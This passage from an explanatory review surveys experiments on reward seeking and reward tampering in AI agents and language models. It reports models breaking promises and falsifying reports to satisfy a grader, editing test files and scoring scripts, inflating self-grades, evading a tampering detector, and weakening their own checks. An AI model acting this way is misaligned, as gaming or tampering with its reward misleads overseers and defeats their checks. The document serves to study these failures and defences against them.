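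Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, replaces the toy model with a general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits the change in a trait's frequency during training into the separate pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each one. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the decomposition in actual reinforcement learning runs. It bears on Turner and Christiano's disagreement about what selection for reward selects for. Whether a model that has learned to seek reward would also tamper with it is a separate question.

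### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The two motives look alike while the reward matches the task, but changing what the agent believes about its reward is one way to tell them apart. The simplest method would be to tell a language model what its grader (the program that scores its answers) rewards. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that capable models recognize this as manipulation. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, and another thought the stated preference was a trap.

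They instead trained the beliefs into the model. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and transcripts, from a fictional world in which it was true, and continued training the model on them. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on this information, so that the model had no behaviour to copy.

Their first attempts, which described only one party's preference, failed. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law requires list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. It inferred that the leadership supported EU law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model might follow the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it.

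The final design sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the opposite. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of programs in which the two copies use comprehensions, the measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues checked this on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified each version correctly. The version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users didn't than when users preferred them and the grader didn't. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained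 to please users slightly favored the grader's preference, and Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version.

#### The o3 results

The main experiment used four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each version, covering every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law, three features of coding style, and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the lean toward the grader grew from the early version to the late one, whichever party it was paired with. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The growth was clear on two of the four core sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

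Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so another version of the test used honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't complete its coding task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs.

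| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as when it believed the grader wanted the task done. The documents mostly made it honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, noted that the grader runs unit tests that would otherwise fail, then made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

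These results count against Turner's premise that a network in training has no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. A language model has already been trained on text about graders before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner had said that the essay didn't analyse this case. There is also some support for Christiano's premise that thinking about the reward process helps an agent earn more reward. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that its model Claude Fable 5 represents graders internally, and that suppressing this representation lowered the reward the model earned in training.

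This evidence does not test Turner's last premise, because nobody offered o3 a button that would give it reward and change what it cared about. A model that follows its grader's preferences is also not necessarily a reward optimiser by Turner's definition. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other goal. In Byrnes's terms, the measure shows that the grader's pull grew relative to that of three other parties, but not that it would outweigh everything else.

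The promise test is more relevant to Cohen and colleagues' argument. The late version could distinguish the grader's verdict (the message) from what its developers meant by it, and mostly acted on the verdict. But the reward process was intact, so the conclusion that such an agent would intervene in it still depends on their other assumptions.

#### Models trained to cheat, and a failed replication

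Redwood Research supplied versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that had learned in training to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The gpt-oss-120b version shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The Kimi K2.5 version shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned test files, so these models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them. This fits the arithmetic of the two weights, in which the weight on reward grows when the agent keeps getting reward without doing the task.

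The o3 trend comes from a single training run, on mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and didn't find the effect. Either Olmo's training didn't make it seek reward, or the documents failed to change its beliefs in a way that affected its code. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either.

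## Experiments in which agents could tamper with their reward

An agent doesn't need to understand its reward process to learn to tamper with it. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small garden in which an agent waters tomato plants by walking onto them. At every step each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out, and the reward is the number of plants that look watered. One square holds a bucket that allows input tampering. An agent on that square has the bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered, so it gets the maximum reward while the plants dry out.

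Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents in the garden for a million steps. One was A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, and the other was Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning. Both agents began with more or less random moves and no information about what the bucket did, and both learned to collect high reward under the bucket and neglect the plants.

Leike and colleagues point out that the agent, like the house robot in the shower, can't tell that its reward is false. For all it knows, the bucket is a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. So the experiment shows what training on a reward that the agent can falsify produces, but not that the agents preferred tomatoes that only looked watered to ones that were. The same suite includes a grid version of the boat race, where an agent earns reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. They classify both environments as "reward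 gaming", although the boat doesn't falsify anything.

### Reward as an object in the room

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) places an agent in a simulated three-dimensional room, where it collects apples. The program that computes the agent's reward can communicate it only by setting the distance between two blocks in the room. The agent receives whatever that distance is when the system reads it, so it can tamper with its reward by picking up the blocks. Moving one block changes the next reward, and moving the other changes every reward after that.

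Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained several agents in this room. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a door was worth 10 and ended the run. They counted a run as tampering if the agent's observed reward ever differed from its true reward by more than 10. A standard agent tampered in 78 per cent of runs and collected a true return of 1.0. A similar agent that received its reward through a secure channel collected 14.8.

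In 6 per cent of runs, the secure agent still disturbed the blocks enough to count as tampering, although it had nothing to gain. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from carelessness, so this figure is a useful estimate of how often accidents happen.

Uesato and colleagues then tried to penalise tampering. They trained a network to detect it, subtracted the network's estimated probability of tampering from the reward, and ended the run when that probability passed one half. The detector caught every tampering run by a standard agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent that trained against the detector eventually found a form of tampering that the detector often missed. This agent tampered in 84 per cent of runs, and in 46 per cent it did so without triggering the detector. When the reward came through the secure channel, the same penalty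 cut accidental tampering from 6 to 2 per cent. A penalty that relies on recognising tampering seems to work best when the agent has little reason to look for a way round it.

One remedy leaves the blocks within reach but removes the benefit of moving them. A supervisor scores each action by how good its long-term consequences are, and the agent tries to maximise only the next score. This alone reduces tampering because the agent no longer plans ahead to reach the blocks, but the agent still grabs them when it happens to be nearby. In *decoupled approval*, the agent also draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

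Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for collecting apples and 0 for moving a block, but moving the block adds 10 to whatever score arrives on that step. An agent that requests a score for the action it has just taken receives 1 for apples and 10 for the block. A decoupled agent requests a score for an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it moves the block on half of its steps, this adds an average of 5 to the score for either action. It then receives an average of 6 for apples and 5 for the block, so the difference is still 1, as the supervisor intended. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be without tampering.

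| Agent | Runs with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, direct policy adjustment | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, direct policy adjustment | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The best decoupled agent tampers no more often than one with a secure reward, which is about as close as an experiment has come to an agent that can tamper but has no reason to. The proof assumes that tampering shifts the scores for all actions equally, so it would not cover an agent that persuaded its supervisor to favor moving blocks in particular. The experiment also depended on a secure reward, because its supervisor was a network taken from the agent that had one.

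### Language models that set their own grade

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests the effect of control over the reward more directly, by comparing three conditions. In "Control", a language model answers a question and its reward is an external score for the answer. In "Selfgrade", the model also grades its own answer between 0 and 1, and that grade is the reward. In "Honest", the model still grades itself, but the reward is the external score.

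The prompts in the last two conditions are identical, so the model can learn whether its grade affects its reward only from the rewards it receives. Any extra grade inflation in Selfgrade must therefore come from the model's control over its reward, not from being asked for a grade.

The theory predicts that a model that optimises its reward will inflate its own grades. If an honest grade would average 0.2, a model that always awards itself 1 gains an average of 0.8 per answer. More generally, the paper proves that if an action that yields the maximum reward of 1 is always available, and every honest action yields at most some $r < 1$, then an agent that chooses an honest action even once loses at least $1 - r$ in reward, however much it discounts the future.

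The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, the external score measured overlap with a reference summary.

Llama's results on summaries were the most extreme. In Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. More than half of the inflation therefore occurred even when grades earned no reward, and control over the reward added about 0.37. On reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation in Selfgrade was only about 0.20. In Honest, it was close to zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic.

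The "Honest" condition doesn't reward accurate grades, so its name is a little misleading. The overconfidence that remains there is probably what the model started with. In Selfgrade, Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The researchers suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflation as two sources of reward, but correct answers earned nothing extra in Selfgrade. More likely, Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and training didn't destroy the ability.

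Of these experiments, Selfgrade comes closest to wireheading in the strict sense, because the model writes the number that becomes its reward. It is also an easy case, since every answer sets the reward and the model doesn't have to find a loophole or break anything. The experiment shows that ordinary training will push such a number up, but it provides much less evidence about whether a model would look for a way to set its own reward.

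### A reward with a ceiling

In Selfgrade, inflating the grade pays the maximum every time. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward that tampering can raise only by a small, fixed amount. An agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of up to 1. It also has three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly. The drive $D$ is the sum of their squares, which is 0.75 at the start, and the agent earns extra reward whenever $D$ falls. Over a whole run this extra reward adds up to

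$$\sum_t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_{\text{start}} - D_{\text{end}} \le 0.75$$

so an agent can't get more relief than it had need to begin with.

Metoyer then gave the agent a button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it is input tampering. The agent sees the levels of its needs, but it can learn what the button does only by pressing it.

A reward maximiser would press the button once or twice and then go to the goal. On every layout Metoyer checked, some route of this kind had a return of at least 1.46, while an agent that never reaches the goal can get at most 0.75. But the trained agents learned to reach the goal reliably in only 2 of 80 training runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 runs without it that used the same random seeds. On a second task, they did so in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

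These agents behaved almost randomly and did not press the button compulsively, as Olds's rats had. Depending on the settings, button presses made up between 6 and 27 per cent of their actions, compared with 14 per cent for an agent choosing at random. Metoyer suggests an untested explanation. A random agent already presses the button often enough to keep its needs low, so it collects nearly all of the extra reward, and these frequent small rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

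Metoyer also charged the agents for each press, training new agents at each price:

| Price per press | Runs that learned the task | Button's share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No button | 20 of 20 | – |

Metoyer had predicted that a deduction of 0.1 per press would be too small, but it was well above the value of a press to the best policy, which was about 0.011 in a simplified version of the grid. The deduction worked where Uesato and colleagues' penalty failed, probably because it applied directly to pressing the button and did not depend on a detector.

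With no extra reward, 11 of 20 runs learned the task. The needs therefore helped learning when the agent could satisfy them only by acting in the world, but hindered it when the agent could reset them. This gives designers a practical reason to protect even a reward that looks too small to be worth tampering with. The result is weaker evidence about what agents want, because an agent that simply maximised its reward would have done the task.

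### Tampering without practice

All of these agents tampered during training and were rewarded for it. It would be more worrying if a model tampered the first time it had the chance.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and others at Anthropic tested whether language models that learn to game their reward will also tamper with it. They trained models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the reward, then put them in a situation where they could edit the code of their own reward function, which they had never practised. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues report in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) that some of the models rewrote the code, in under 1 per cent of attempts. The rate is low, but the models had carried something over from gaming to tampering. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence as "weakly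 plausible", partly because ordinary training may never include such a series of tasks.

Studies without preparatory training are harder to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into a text version of the tomato garden. The prompt described the grid and the possible actions, but not the goal or what earned reward. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a true score of 3.4, and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.7 and 3.6. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both.

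Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps consistent with models exploiting the bucket. But an agent that did this systematically could get about 55, and nobody had told the models that it mattered whether the plants looked watered. They may have moved onto the square by chance. In another grid, one model seemed willing to let itself be shut down, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

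Çağatan and Zhao did train smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on other grids. In the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to earn an observed reward of about 22 by stepping back and forth, while making almost no progress around the track. Before training, they had shown no such gap between observed reward and progress. This is clear evidence of gaming under training pressure, but it doesn't show whether the models would tamper with their reward.

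In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave language-model agents the more realistic job of improving a machine-learning program's test score. The agents could edit the script that computed the score and could read the hidden test data. Their instructions were to improve the score and didn't mention tampering. The agents edited the scoring script in half of the runs and never tried to read the hidden data. When Atinafu and Cohen computed the score with an untouched copy of the script outside the agents' workspace, no tampering succeeded, but runs took 25 to 31 per cent longer.

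The figure of one half needs careful interpretation because it counts any edit to the scoring script as an attempt, although the reported scores were well above the true ones. Atinafu and Cohen also ran two agent designs equally often and got exactly one half with both language models. This would happen if one design always edited the script and the other never did, in which case the result would reflect the agent design more than the tendencies of language models.

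### Cheating on coding tests

Most of the recent evidence comes from training models to write code, where the reward usually depends on passing tests. A model can tamper with this reward by editing the tests, or game it by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Researchers tend to call both "reward hacking" and often report a single combined rate.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) isolates the first case fairly well, because its models can write to both the solution and the test file. Some models learned to exploit this access through reinforcement learning alone. Others learned to exploit it only if their earlier training had included examples of cheating, though even a few were enough.

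In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented this other misbehavior, although the model kept cheating. So the wider misconduct seems to depend on how the model interprets its cheating, and not just on the reward it gets.

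Later attempts to use this idea have had less success. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and found that this didn't protect them from becoming misaligned when they later learned to hack on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. As a control, the researchers trained other models on the same problems with the loopholes closed, to separate the effects of cheating from those of extra coding practice.

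Training a model for good character doesn't seem to prevent cheating either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b still learned to hack coding tasks when rewarded for it, after training meant to give them stable values. The tests used afterwards contradicted the stated task, so a model could pass only by cheating.

### Whether closing the channel removes the disposition

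Nearly all these experiments compare an agent that had a way to tamper with its reward throughout training with a different agent that never had one. This comparison shows that agents without a way to tamper usually learn the task, but not what happens when designers remove it from an agent that has already learned to use it, or provide it to an agent that hasn't. Testing this requires making the change partway through the experiment and observing the same agent before and after.

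The design of the self-grading experiment suggests what would happen if the researchers took a model that had learned to award itself 1 and moved it to the Honest condition. Its reward would no longer depend on its grade, so training would not consistently push the grade down. The model would probably keep inflating its grade. If the researchers later reconnected the grade to the reward, the model would receive the maximum from its first answer.

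Blocking a way of tampering discourages an agent from trying it only if trying leaves the agent worse off. An agent that keeps pulling a lever that does nothing loses time, and an agent that presses a button with a penalty of 0.1 loses reward, so training will gradually make these actions rarer. Even then, the agent may only learn that tampering isn't worthwhile in the present circumstances.

Retraining has had mixed results at best. According to Uuk and colleagues, Denison and others trained their models not to game the earlier tasks and also gave them harmlessness training, but neither eliminated the tampering. In Anthropic's production study, standard safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in conversation but did not remove its disposition to misbehave, which still appeared when it worked as an agent.

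Atinafu and Cohen's results may support the same conclusion. They report a single attempt rate of one half for their ordinary agents, and the rate of successful tampering when the script was unprotected was also one half. If the attempt rate also covers the protected runs, the agents must have edited the script about as often when doing so could no longer affect their score. This isn't certain, because according to the paper's abstract, locking the script eliminated attempts.

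There is even less evidence about agents that couldn't tamper with their reward during training. No experiment here took an agent with a secure reward, such as the apple collector that scored 14.8, and then let it read its reward from the blocks. Højmark and colleagues' work on o3 suggests that a model can come to aim at satisfying its grader while the reward process stays intact. Such an agent might be ready to tamper with its reward the first time it could, though a model that tries to satisfy its grader wouldn't necessarily rewrite it.

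In practice, developers concentrate on closing the channels that allow reward hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, says that the model tended early on to hack its reward, for instance by recovering leaked solutions to coding tasks. The developers had a separate agent search the training environments for weaknesses. It found many that they had missed, and they kept patching until it found no more. This should keep training from rewarding those hacks, which is valuable if the habit comes from practice. But it can't show what the model would do with a weakness that the searching agent also missed.

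The same limit applies to measuring finished models. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering skill, keeps its grader offline and out of the agents' reach, so editing the checking tools in the workspace does not affect the score. Reviewers went through all 2,912 runs by 14 models and set the scores of eight (about 0.3 per cent) to zero because they came from other kinds of exploit. Some agents also tried to download material, but every attempt failed. According to the benchmark's report, seeing no attempts would not establish that a model has no tendency to exploit.

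Closing a channel late may not undo earlier tampering. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite the software around them, including the parts that check their work, and pass each version on to the next round. If one round weakens a check, later rounds inherit the weaker check even if they would not have made the change themselves.
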